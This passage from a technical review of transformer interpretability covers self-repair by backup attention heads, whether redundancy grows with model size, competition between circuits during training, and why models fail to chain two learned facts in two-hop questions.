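McDougall and colleagues had already described both kinds of head. When name movers promote a name, negative heads suppress it more, and backup heads attend to it less and so copy it less. Weakening the name movers therefore causes both kinds of head to raise the right answer's lead. They attributed 39% of the self-repair in IOI to the two negative heads, which leaves a large share for the backup heads.

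A separate study, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), supports this reading of the backup heads. In the intact model, the eight backups together already added 0.57 to the right answer's lead. After the researchers removed the name movers, the backups added 1.68. The increase grew as they removed more name movers, which fits the gradual response in the dose experiments. It was also specific to the name movers, since removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not single out the backups in the same way.

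Gong and colleagues then removed the name movers but froze the backups at their normal outputs. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response affects the answer. But this test can't show whether the backups were recruited or released, because freezing a backup that normally works against the answer would also preserve that effect.

There is therefore strong evidence that head 10.7 was already working against the right answer before anything was removed. The same is true of the true-or-false neurons that lower the right answer's lead in the intact models. Ahmad and colleagues have shown that the backup name movers respond gradually, but not that these heads were already working against the answer.

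Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law's line overestimates them. This matters for ordinary ablations, because replacing head 9.6 with its average activity gave a dose outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs. The IOI fits are also sensitive to which doses are included. When Ahmad and colleagues left out the measurement at a dose of 1, two of the later heads no longer qualified, and one earlier head, which the core can't influence, newly qualified. Both tasks have one-word answers, so it is unknown whether the law holds when a model writes longer text.

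### Why single ablations do not add up

Researchers can't infer redundancy from the small effect of removing one circuit, because the apparent spare may have been counteracting that circuit. Suppose circuit A adds 2 to the right answer's lead. In one network, circuit B subtracts 60% of whatever A adds. In another, B is a spare that adds 1.2 only when A is missing. The table shows how far the lead falls after each ablation.

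| Circuits removed | B opposes A | B is a spare for A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | −1.2 (the lead rises) | 0 |
| Both | 0.8 | 2 |
| Sum of the two separate effects | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Removing circuit A alone gives the same result in both networks, and the difference shows only when circuit B is removed too. In both networks, removing the two circuits together has a larger effect than the sum of removing each alone. Gong and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

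Adding the effects of separate removals can also overestimate their combined effect, as it does for an AND gate or for circuits in series. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) gives an example from four models, using induction heads, which continue repeated text. In each model, the five strongest induction heads, the rest of the group they belong to, and the whole group were removed separately. The effects of the first two removals added up to well over the effect of the third.

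*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that such interactions are part of most patching results. The measured effect of patching one head includes a term for how that effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. For backup name movers, this term is negative and hides their importance. Interactions can also make a larger ablation less harmful. Removing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowered the IOI logit difference by 3.7, while removing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.7. With the circuit gone, the other 118 heads must on balance have favoured the wrong name.

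The five relations can therefore overlap. Head 10.7 reads the name movers' output, so it is in series with them, but it also opposes them. Relations can probably also vary between inputs, and an average over many prompts would hide this, just as it hides routing.

### Whether redundancy grows with model size

Larger models have more room for spare circuits, so one might expect them to tolerate damage better. The most direct evidence points the other way. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models on IOI. They ablated heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits in every model, then split the response into parts:

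harm = direct loss − release − backup − normalisation.

Release is the weakening of heads that suppress copied words, backup is the net response of all other heads and MLP blocks, and normalisation is the effect of LayerNorm. All figures in the table are in logits, except those in the last column.

| Parameters | Direct loss | Release | Backup | Normalisation | Harm | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
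| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss, and the two largest for about a third of it. In the smallest model, most of the compensation came from suppressing heads that opposed the right answer less than usual. These heads normally cut the right answer's lead by an amount equal to 25% of that lead, compared with 5% in the largest model. But weaker suppression in larger models doesn't explain the whole trend, because the large drop in compensation between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters came from the backup response.

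A different measure suggests more redundancy in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues found that 90% of the positive response from backup heads came from nine heads in the smallest model, one in the 1B model and 34 in the largest. When they prevented those 34 heads from responding, the harm rose by 0.30 logits, although the net response of all the attention heads outside the ablated and suppressing groups was 0.07. The largest model may therefore have many backups whose help is partly cancelled by other heads, though Gupta and colleagues have not tested this.

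They found a similar trend when they damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights less precisely. The share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% across the OPT models. But these results all come from one task, with one training run at each size.

Other comparisons across sizes are harder to interpret because a given number of heads is a smaller share of a larger model. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, removing the five induction heads did little damage in GPT-2 Medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 Large (3.6%). This could reflect strong compensation in larger models, or just the smaller share of heads removed. The same problem affects *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how Pythia models handle ambiguous words. Ablating heads did about 30 times more damage in a 14-million-parameter model than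 in one with 410 million, but the larger model has 16 times as many heads.

So no study here shows that redundancy grows with size. To find out, researchers could identify two circuits, A and B, that do the same job in models of several sizes. They could then remove A, B and both, and calculate

(E_AB − E_A − E_B) / E_AB,

where each E is the fall in the right answer's lead. The score is 1 if either circuit is enough by itself, 0 if their effects add up and −1 if the behaviour needs both. Opposition can also give a high score (1.5 in the example above), but E_B is then negative, whereas removing a spare never raises the lead. The comparison would need several tasks and several training runs at each size, with doses that stay within the range of the circuits' normal activity. Redundancy would be growing with scale if the score rose with model size while E_A and E_B stayed at zero or above.

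## How circuits for one behaviour compete during training

Circuits also affect one another during training. When two circuits can do the same job, one may displace the other, and the network's answers might then change on unusual inputs but stay the same on ordinary ones. The quantization model doesn't include this displacement. It assumes that a network learns its quanta in a fixed order and keeps them all, so more training or data can only add quanta.

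Much of the evidence comes from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

### The induction head

The best-known circuit for in-context learning is the induction head, which also forms one stage of the IOI circuit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes it as a pair of attention heads in different layers that continue a repeated sequence. For example, if a prompt mentions "Zorbin Tak" and later reaches "Zorbin" again, the pair predicts "Tak".

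1. At "Tak", the earlier head attends to the previous word and writes into the residual stream that "Zorbin" came just before.
2. At the second "Zorbin", the later head compares the current word with these records and attends to the position where they match, which is "Tak".
3. The later head copies "Tak" to the output.

The circuit works for names that never appeared in training, because it only has to match one word with another. If "Zorbin" has been followed twice by "Tak" and once by "smiled", the later head averages over those words and gives "Tak" a probability of about two thirds. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes that these heads form very early in training at every model size, if the model has at least two layers and several heads.

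### Four ways to predict a sequence

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task that a network can solve with or without an induction head. Each input is a sequence of up to 256 states generated by a Markov chain with ten possible states, so the next state depends only on the current one. Before training, they drew K chains at random, each a table of transition probabilities, and generated every training sequence from one of them.

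A network can generalise, by estimating probabilities from the sequence itself, or memorise, by working out which of the K chains produced the sequence and recalling that chain's table. It can also use either the frequencies of single states or those of neighbouring pairs. This gives four predictors, and Gibson and colleagues derived the best version of each. Let μ be the current state and τ a possible next one. The two generalising predictors estimate the probability of τ as

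1-Gen: (n_τ + 1) / (n + 10)

2-Gen: (m + 1) / (n_μ + 10),

where n is the length of the sequence so far, n_τ is how often τ has appeared, n_μ is how often μ has appeared before, and m is how often τ came straight after it. The two memorising predictors use

Σ w_k·T_k(μ→τ), summed over the K chains,

where T_k(μ→τ) is the transition probability in chain k and w_k is the probability that chain k produced the sequence. 1-Mem works out w_k from the frequencies of single states, and 2-Mem from the transitions.

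Suppose state 7 makes up 8 of the first 50 states and followed 6 of the 10 earlier appearances of the current state. 1-Gen then gives state 7 a probability of 15%, and 2-Gen gives it 35%. If 2-Mem has already identified the chain, it gives the exact probability from the table. Memorising therefore needs a shorter sequence, but it fails on chains that were not in the training set.

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues split a two-layer transformer into 23 edges. They replaced the signal on each edge with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. They kept the edges that mattered most, ablated all the others together, and then added or removed a few edges where this helped.

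| Predictor | First attention block | First MLP block | Second attention block | Second MLP block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | averages over the sequence | converts the frequencies into a prediction | unused | unused |
| 1-Mem | averages over the sequence | combines the frequencies with the current state | one edge to the output | helps to recall the chain's table |
| 2-Gen | attends to the previous state | encodes each pair of states | attends to states that followed the current one | converts the result into a prediction |
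| 2-Mem | attends to the previous state | encodes each pair of states | averages over the sequence | recalls the chain's table |

The 2-Gen circuit is an induction head with an extra encoding step. It shares its whole first layer with 2-Mem, but its second attention block uses the encoded pairs differently. In 2-Mem, that block's average serves as a code for the chain. When the researchers copied this code from a sequence produced by chain B into one produced by chain A, the network predicted according to chain B. With 64 or 128 chains, the traced 2-Mem circuit needed many more edges to work well, although copying the code still had the same effect.

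### What determines which circuit governs

Every network began with 1-Gen. What came next depended on the number of chains:

- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network moved to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem.
- With more than about 94, it jumped to 2-Gen. If there were fewer than about 7,000, it would later drift to 2-Mem.
- Above about 7,000, it should stay with 2-Gen however long training lasts. This threshold comes from fitting a curve to how long the 2-Gen phase lasted, and a separate extrapolation put it near 5,000.

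In the middle range, the network learns to predict new chains, but further training makes those predictions worse, even though its loss on the training chains keeps falling.

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, but the induction head takes about the same time regardless. Gibson and colleagues describe the competition with a simple mixture,

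prediction = θ·(circuit A) + (1 − θ)·(circuit B).

Training raises θ when A predicts better than B. It also changes each circuit in proportion to its share of the mixture, so at θ = 0.9 circuit A gets a training signal nine times as strong as B's, other things being equal. A small early lead can therefore decide the outcome, even if the other circuit would have been better in the end. With 94 chains, some of 64 runs from different random starting points formed an induction head early, and the rest had not formed one after 50,000 steps.

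Two interventions support this account. Slowing the learning of the induction head's first step, without changing the network's design, roughly doubled the threshold. Speeding up memorisation by giving the network the identity of the current chain raised the threshold about tenfold.

The induction head forms abruptly because its two steps depend on each other. In a simplified network, Gibson and colleagues reduced the head to two numbers, one for attention to the previous state and one for matching. Near the start of training, increasing either number alone barely lowers the loss. Small statistical regularities in the sequences increase both numbers until the loss suddenly drops. The solvable model by Nam and colleagues similarly multiplies two weights, but in the induction head the two factors are identifiable steps of a circuit.

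The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity. In a simplified 2-Mem circuit, enlarging the code for the chain raised the threshold roughly exponentially, up to a point, and removing a layer from the second MLP block lowered it tenfold. A larger network might therefore end up memorising where a smaller one would keep generalising, and so handle new chains less well. Gibson and colleagues have not shown this in full transformers of different sizes.

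### Circuits that compete and help each other form

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that two circuits in a two-layer transformer compete for one layer and share the other. They showed the transformer two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character to label. The third always belonged to the same class as one of the first two, and each of the 12,800 classes kept the same label throughout training. The transformer could therefore copy the label of the matching character, which is in-context learning, or recall the label from training.

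Early in training, the network labelled a character by following the prompt. It later switched to combining the prompt with memory, recalling which label belonged to the character but choosing only among labels in the prompt. Both strategies give the same answer on ordinary training sequences, so accuracy there would not reveal the switch. Singh and colleagues detected it by swapping the two labels in the prompt. The network gave the swapped label early in training, but by the end it gave the label it had learned.

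In both strategies, second-layer heads attend to a label and copy it to the output. In in-context learning, they form an induction head together with first-layer heads that attend to the previous token, which links each label to its character. In the later strategy, the first-layer heads attend mainly to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier versions of the network, its behaviour barely changed, except in versions from before the second-layer circuit had formed. When they froze the first layer instead, the network no longer switched strategies.

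The shared layer also lets one strategy help the other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network went a long time without improving. Given second-layer weights from a finished run of the original task, it learned quickly. Those weights might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on the recall strategy. Weights saved after roughly 10 to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not. Once the recall strategy had fully formed, in-context learning never appeared, even on data that allowed it.

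Singh and colleagues summarise the dynamics in a toy model with four vectors, a, b, c and d, and target values marked with stars:

loss = (|a\*b\*c\* − abc|² + μ)·|d\*b\*c\* − dbc|² + α·|ad|².

The product abc stands for in-context learning and dbc for the recall strategy. Both strategies need b and c, so progress on either helps the other. The last term raises the loss when the network keeps both a and d, which represents the competition for the first layer. Because d is longer than a, the network learns it more slowly. If μ is above zero, only the recall strategy can reduce the loss to zero, so a forms first and then fades as d grows.

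If μ is zero, the model predicts that the faster strategy will last. Singh and colleagues approximated this condition by making the matching character in the prompt identical to the one the network had to label, which makes in-context learning easier. In-context learning then persisted, even in a 12-layer transformer. Without that change, in-context learning declined much more slowly in the 12-layer network than in the small one and had not disappeared from the larger network by the end of training.

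### Grokking

Grokking is an earlier example of one circuit displacing another. A small network learning modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock, can get every training example right long before it stops failing on nearly all new ones. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to a memorising circuit that forms quickly and a generalising circuit that forms slowly but needs smaller weights to produce the same logits. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty proportional to the square of the weights' norm (their overall size). A circuit that produces the same logits with half the norm has a quarter of the penalty, so training gradually strengthens the generalising circuit and weakens the memorising one.

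A memorising circuit needs larger weights for each extra example, while a generalising one does not. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical amount of data at which the two are equally efficient. Near that point, one network settled at 83% accuracy on new examples. When the researchers took a network that had already grokked and continued training it on a much smaller set of examples, it went back to memorising.

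The networks here switch from memorising to generalising, while those of Gibson and colleagues switch from generalising to memorising. In both cases, the circuit that forms faster comes first, and the one with the lower final loss, including any penalty on the weights, then takes over. More varied data favours the generalising circuit in both.

### Evidence from pretrained language models

The numbers from these small networks may not carry over to language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, notes that grokking experiments differ from language model training in the amount of data, the weight decay and the number of passes over the data. It finds no study showing that the quantitative conclusions of grokking experiments transfer. The more general claim that training can change which mechanism a model uses has some support. For instance, *(How) Do Language Models Track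 State?* (2025) found that GPT-2 and Pythia models learned one of two mechanisms for the same tracking task, and that the tasks they had trained on beforehand could change which one they learned.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied 12 pretrained models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In Pythia, induction heads appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads and lost their induction behaviour as the function-vector behaviour grew, but no head changed in the opposite direction.

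Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, this harmed learning from examples in the prompt about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads did much more damage, and the difference grew with model size. Induction heads may therefore be a simpler circuit that helps the model develop the more complex function-vector heads. Alternatively, some heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall during training only because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with little induction behaviour also does substantial harm.

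Induction heads remain useful, however. In all but the smallest models, removing them reduced the benefit of a long context for predicting ordinary text more than removing function-vector heads did. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on sequences of arbitrary tokens. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance.

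### An ability that gets worse while the loss improves

Average loss can hide such changes. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed performance on the IOI task through Pythia's training, counting how often a model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one. In the model with 160 million parameters, this share fell from near chance to 32% at step 2,000, then rose to nearly 100%. Meanwhile, the loss on ordinary text fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. The dip also appeared in nine other training runs of that model, and in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

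This happened because two circuits developed at different times. At the low point, a group of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output, but the head that later suppresses this name gave it less than 1% of its attention, compared with 85% a thousand steps later. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced only this head's weights in the early models with its final weights, the correct name's average lead rose by 35% to 68% of its eventual gain.

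Neither circuit displaced the other, so their contributions add, though one is negative. But this still breaks the quantization model's rule that a newly learned quantum lowers the loss wherever it applies. Copying names presumably helps on most text but hurts on these sentences until suppression develops. Dahiya and Blondin don't know why copying comes first. They raise the possibility that suppression becomes useful only once copying has made the repeated name a likely answer. If so, that would be another reason to doubt that quanta have a fixed ranking.

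*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found a similar order on a labelling task in OLMo-2, a family of open models. The models first learned to copy a repeated label. On prompts where no label repeated, the 1-billion-parameter model gave a label 60% to 73% of the time at the first three checkpoints, but 3% to 17% at the last three.

Such dips, like any change in a narrow ability, barely affect the average loss. A switch like the one Singh and colleagues found would be even harder to see, because the two circuits produce different outputs only on inputs that are rare in training.

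### Sudden reversals in larger models

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, report much faster reversals in OLMo3, a later family of open models. In one test, the prompt gives a series of sums with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model must solve a final sum whose answer breaks the pattern. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets stayed stable throughout training.

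The reversals also appeared in the models' probabilities, so they are not an artefact of measuring accuracy. A single further training step hardly changed the answers, and averaging five saved versions of the model reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suggest that circuits for general rules compete with circuits for shallow patterns, and that recent training data determines which ones control the answers. They infer this from the model's answers and have not traced the circuits.

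The model may have kept both circuits the whole time while the balance between them shifted. In a choice between two answers, changing the right answer's lead from 2 logits to −2 lowers its probability from 88% to 12%. Accuracy returned to almost the same level within 20 billion tokens, so such a shift seems more likely than the model losing a circuit and relearning it.

In these models, greater size mostly favoured the general rule. On some tests, the 7-billion-parameter model followed the shallow pattern throughout training, while the 32-billion-parameter model often did not. The capacity threshold in the Markov-chain networks would suggest the opposite. The difference may arise because language models train on text that is too varied to memorise. But comparing only one saved version of each model could still make an ability appear to fall with size, if the larger model was saved during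 a reversal.

The choice of training data can also stabilise the behaviour. Wen and colleagues continued training a saved version of the 32-billion-parameter model on text from periods when its score on the sums had improved, and the model kept solving the sums. With text from periods when the score had worsened, it settled on the pattern instead. With randomly chosen text, it continued to switch between the two.

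## Whether a model that knows two steps can chain them

The simplest test of whether a model can use circuits in series is a two-hop question. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to work out that the state is Texas (the "bridge entity", which the question doesn't mention) and then recall the capital of Texas.

A model that writes out its reasoning can write "Texas" and then answer an ordinary question about it. To test what a model can do internally, researchers therefore make it answer immediately. Models then often fail to combine facts they know. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, tested two older models on questions from the MQuAKE dataset. On two-hop questions where the model knew both facts, GPT-J-6B got 44% right and Llama 3 8B got 59%.

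### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The usual explanation of a correct answer is that early layers find the bridge entity and later layers look up the fact about it. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their method describes the model's activity in terms of features, which are units that often respond to a recognisable concept.

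1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Separately, the word "capital" activates features that lead the model to name some capital.
3. The Texas features and the "name a capital" features together raise the score of "Austin".

The trace also contains a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. The model could have learned this shortcut from training text that mentions the two cities together. A right answer is therefore poor evidence that a model chained the two steps.

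Interventions provide better evidence. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "name a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from a similar question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". A shortcut from Dallas couldn't produce that answer, so the later steps must use the bridge entity. The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas rather than the shortcut.

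Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but the pattern seems to be common for questions about capitals. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes an automated search through traces of 100 such questions, half about US states and half about countries. The search found a group of features for the bridge entity in 97 traces, and human reviewers found such features in two of the other three. However, these facts are very well known, and we can't tell from the presence of a Texas feature in a trace how much the answer depended on it.

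### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

A transformer runs through its layers once for each token it produces. If it identifies the bridge entity in layer 20 but can look up the next fact only in layer 10, it can't go back to look it up. The second fact has to be available in a later layer than the one that identifies the bridge entity.

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, showed how this constraint can make a network fail even when it knows every fact it needs. They invented a world of 2,000 entities with 20 random facts each, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts. They also trained it on two-hop questions built from only 95% of the facts. Below, "practised" facts are the 95% used in these questions, and "isolated" facts are the other 5%, which the network saw only as single statements.

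After about 14,000 training steps, the network had learned over 99% of the training data but could answer at most 9% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Its accuracy on these questions approached 100% only after around 50 times as many steps, another case of grokking. After 2 million steps, it still failed on questions that chained two isolated facts.

To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues used activation patching and the logit lens, which converts an internal state directly into word scores, as if it came from the last layer. In an everyday example, "Barack's wife was born in" should lead to "1964". The trained network would handle it like this:

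1. At "wife", the layers up to layer 5 look up the first fact, and the state there comes to represent Michelle.
2. At "born in", the state after layer 5 still represents only the relation, with nothing about Barack or his wife.
3. Layers 6 to 8 bring the two together, look up Michelle's year of birth and output "1964".

The third step formed during the long delay. Before that, the network had mostly memorised the answers to its training questions. Wang and colleagues explain the switch by efficiency, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition. With 7.2 training questions per practised fact, a network that memorises has to store 40,000 facts and about 274,000 answers, while one that chains needs at most two copies of the facts. With more questions per fact, there are more answers to memorise, and the switch came sooner. At 18 questions per fact, the network answered 96.7% of new questions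 before it had finished fitting the training data. Adding entities while keeping the ratio fixed made little difference.

The need for two copies also explains the failure. The network looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. Training on two-hop questions rewards it for storing a copy of each practised fact in the upper layers, but nothing rewards it for storing isolated facts there.

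A second task supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of network to compare two entities, such as which of two people is older. The comparison also requires two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other, so the network did both at the same time in its lower layers. On this task, it also succeeded with isolated facts. The difficulty therefore seems to come from using one fact to look up the next, rather than from combining facts.

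### Which of the two steps fails

Wang and colleagues tested isolated facts only in combination with each other. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the experiment with a transformer and world of the same size, and tested all four combinations of practised and isolated facts. The same 2,000 isolated facts were used in both positions. After 3.5 million training steps, the network correctly answered all questions that combined two practised facts. It got over 80% right when only the first fact was isolated, but almost none whenever the second was.

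Zhang and colleagues first asked why isolated facts work as a first step. Many facts can lead to the same bridge entity, as "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both lead to Michelle. They took the layer-5 state that one such fact produced and copied it into a two-hop question that reached the entity through a different fact. If the network represents Michelle the same way in both cases, the answer should not change.

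This usually failed early in training. The success rate for states from practised facts then rose along with accuracy on new questions that combined two practised facts. The rate for states from isolated facts rose later, along with accuracy on questions that began with an isolated fact. Replacing the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the network was using it. Once the lower layers represent an entity the same way regardless of how they reach it, the upper layers can continue from any first fact.

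Two further experiments show what the upper layers do. In the first, Zhang and colleagues used a single linear formula to predict the network's final state from its state at an earlier layer. For single facts, this worked almost perfectly from layer 5 onwards, because the answer was already present and the upper layers only converted it into an output. For two-hop questions, the formula fitted much less well at layer 5 and improved over the following layers, as the network retrieved the bridge entity and used it.

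In the second experiment, they blocked attention from the position that produces the answer to the earlier position that holds the entity, three neighbouring layers at a time. For single facts, this greatly reduced accuracy in the lower layers but had little effect in layers 6 to 8. For two-hop questions the pattern reversed, and blocking layers 6 to 8 cut accuracy to nearly zero. So when the network learns "Michelle was born in 1964" as a single fact, training doesn't teach its upper layers to look it up.

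### Two remedies

If this diagnosis is right, teaching the upper layers the isolated facts should fix the problem. Zhang and colleagues collected the layer-5 states that represented each entity and relation, fed them in pairs into layer 6, and trained layers 6 to 8 to output the right answers. They alternated this with ordinary training. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact improved substantially, although training included no two-hop questions about those facts.

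The form of the input also matters. In one variant, Zhang and colleagues fed the upper four layers the network's initial codes for the entity and relation instead of layer-5 states. The network then answered nearly 100% of questions correctly when the first fact was practised and the second was isolated. But accuracy fell from over 80% to about 6% when the first fact was isolated and the second was practised, and was only about 4% when both were isolated. The extra training had apparently disturbed the shared representation that lets isolated facts serve as a first step. Training the two halves of the network separately raised the last two figures to 25% and 15%.

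The other remedy changes the architecture. In a looped transformer, the internal state passes through the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues made the upper four layers identical to the lower four, so any fact the network can look up on the first pass it can also look up on the second. Wang and colleagues had tried sharing layers in a similar way and found that the network learned to chain isolated facts, though much more slowly than practised ones. The table gives Zhang and colleagues' results for GPT-style models. The last column gives results for real facts from Wikidata, written in ordinary language.

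| First fact | Second fact | Standard, invented facts | Looped, invented facts | Looped, real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| practised | practised | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| isolated | practised | over 80% | 97% | 98% |
| practised | isolated | almost 0% | 97% | 79% |
| isolated | isolated | almost 0% | 84% | 66% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Zhang and colleagues report lower accuracy for the looped network on invented facts, at 80% when the first fact was isolated and 60% when both were. With a design based on Llama, accuracy on two isolated facts was 54% for invented facts and 62% for real ones. The size of the gain is uncertain, but every version scored far above the near-zero baseline.

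Looping seems to work by giving the bridge entity the same form as an ordinary input. Zhang and colleagues compared the state that represents the bridge entity at layer 5 with the state of the same entity at layer 1 when it appears as a word in the question. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.003 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one. Written reasoning has a similar effect, because once a model writes "Michelle", the word becomes input to the first layer. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network trained to write out the bridge entity reached nearly 100% accuracy on two isolated facts.

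Even the data on real facts was unusually favourable. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least about 5.4 training questions per fact to learn to chain practised facts, and they chose a densely connected part of Wikidata to supply 7.2. They cite an estimate of only about 0.5 questions per fact for a standard collection of multi-step questions. Ordinary text probably gives a model plenty of practice at chaining famous facts but very little at chaining obscure ones.

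### Teaching pretrained models invented facts

Small transformers trained on a single task may not behave like language models. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) taught invented facts to four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The facts came in pairs, for example that Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (in which city was Russ's spouse born?), answered both directly and step by step. For another 243 pairs, it included only the two separate facts.

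The models did well on two-hop questions about those 243 pairs when they wrote out the steps, but their accuracy stayed at chance when they had to answer directly. For the two models whose loss the researchers could measure, the loss on the right answer was about the same as on an answer picked at random from the test set.

They then tried to fix this in Llama 3 8B. If the only problem had been that the models stored some facts in the wrong order, about half of the pairs should have been in the right order by chance, giving an accuracy of around 50%. To force the right order, the researchers trained only layers 0 to 12 on the first fact in each pair and only layers 12 to 24 on the second. The model still couldn't chain them. They also trained the model to represent the bridge entity midway through its layers, which it learned to do for the training questions but not for new ones.

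Llama 3 8B did answer some questions directly when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. But a document containing both facts can teach a model to associate Russ with Showing directly. When both facts are in the prompt, attention heads can read them there, so the model doesn't need to recall either one.

The clearest success came from mixing invented and real facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact in each pair, such as that an invented person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, the model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions directly. No document connects the invented person with Scala's creator, so the model must have combined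 the two facts itself. But knowing both facts would have been enough to answer about 64% of the questions, so the model failed on most of those it had the knowledge to answer.

Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can combine two separately learned facts as long as one is natural, but in their experiment the natural fact always came second. The contrast with the fully invented pairs surprised them, and they don't explain it, but it matches the pattern that Zhang and colleagues later found. The fact about Scala's creator could have appeared in many contexts during pretraining, including as the second step of a chain. Hay's birthplace was an isolated fact, and models fail to use isolated facts as a second step.

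Training the second facts into later layers should then have helped, but it didn't. The reason may be the form of the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an output when it learns about Russ's marriage, and to read "Hay" as an input when it learns about Hay's birthplace. The model may be unable to use the output form to look up the next fact. In the forced-order experiment, the later layers learned about Hay from questions that contained the name. In Zhang and colleagues' first remedy, the upper layers learned from the states that the lower layers produce as bridge entities, and the model could chain the facts. A fact in a later layer may therefore help only if the model can look it up from the form of the bridge entity that earlier layers produce.

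Balesni and colleagues' training data could also have contained too few two-hop questions to teach chaining. It had one for every two practised facts, far below the ratio at which the small transformers learned to chain. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that nobody knows whether pretraining text has a higher ratio.

### When the bridge entity arrives too late

Models also fail on pairs of real facts, and timing may be the reason. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is" in Llama 2 7B. The right answer is Leopold. Two possible wrong answers are Maria, who is Mozart's mother and the bridge entity, and Constanze, who is Mozart's wife. In 568 such cases, the model favoured the right answer 52.3% of the time, the bridge entity 42.4% and the other wrong answer 5.3%. When it failed, it had usually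 stopped after the first step.

Yu and colleagues found that the model stores what it knows about each person mainly in layers 7 to 20, and picks out the requested relative in layers 20 to 31. When the model failed, information about Maria reached the later positions around layer 28. The remaining layers raised the score of "Leopold", but the information about Maria raised the score of "Maria" more. This partly supports the earlier "hopping too late" hypothesis that the model resolves the first fact when few useful layers remain. The finding also differs from the missing-copy explanation, because the later layers do contain some of the second fact, but its effect on the score is outweighed.

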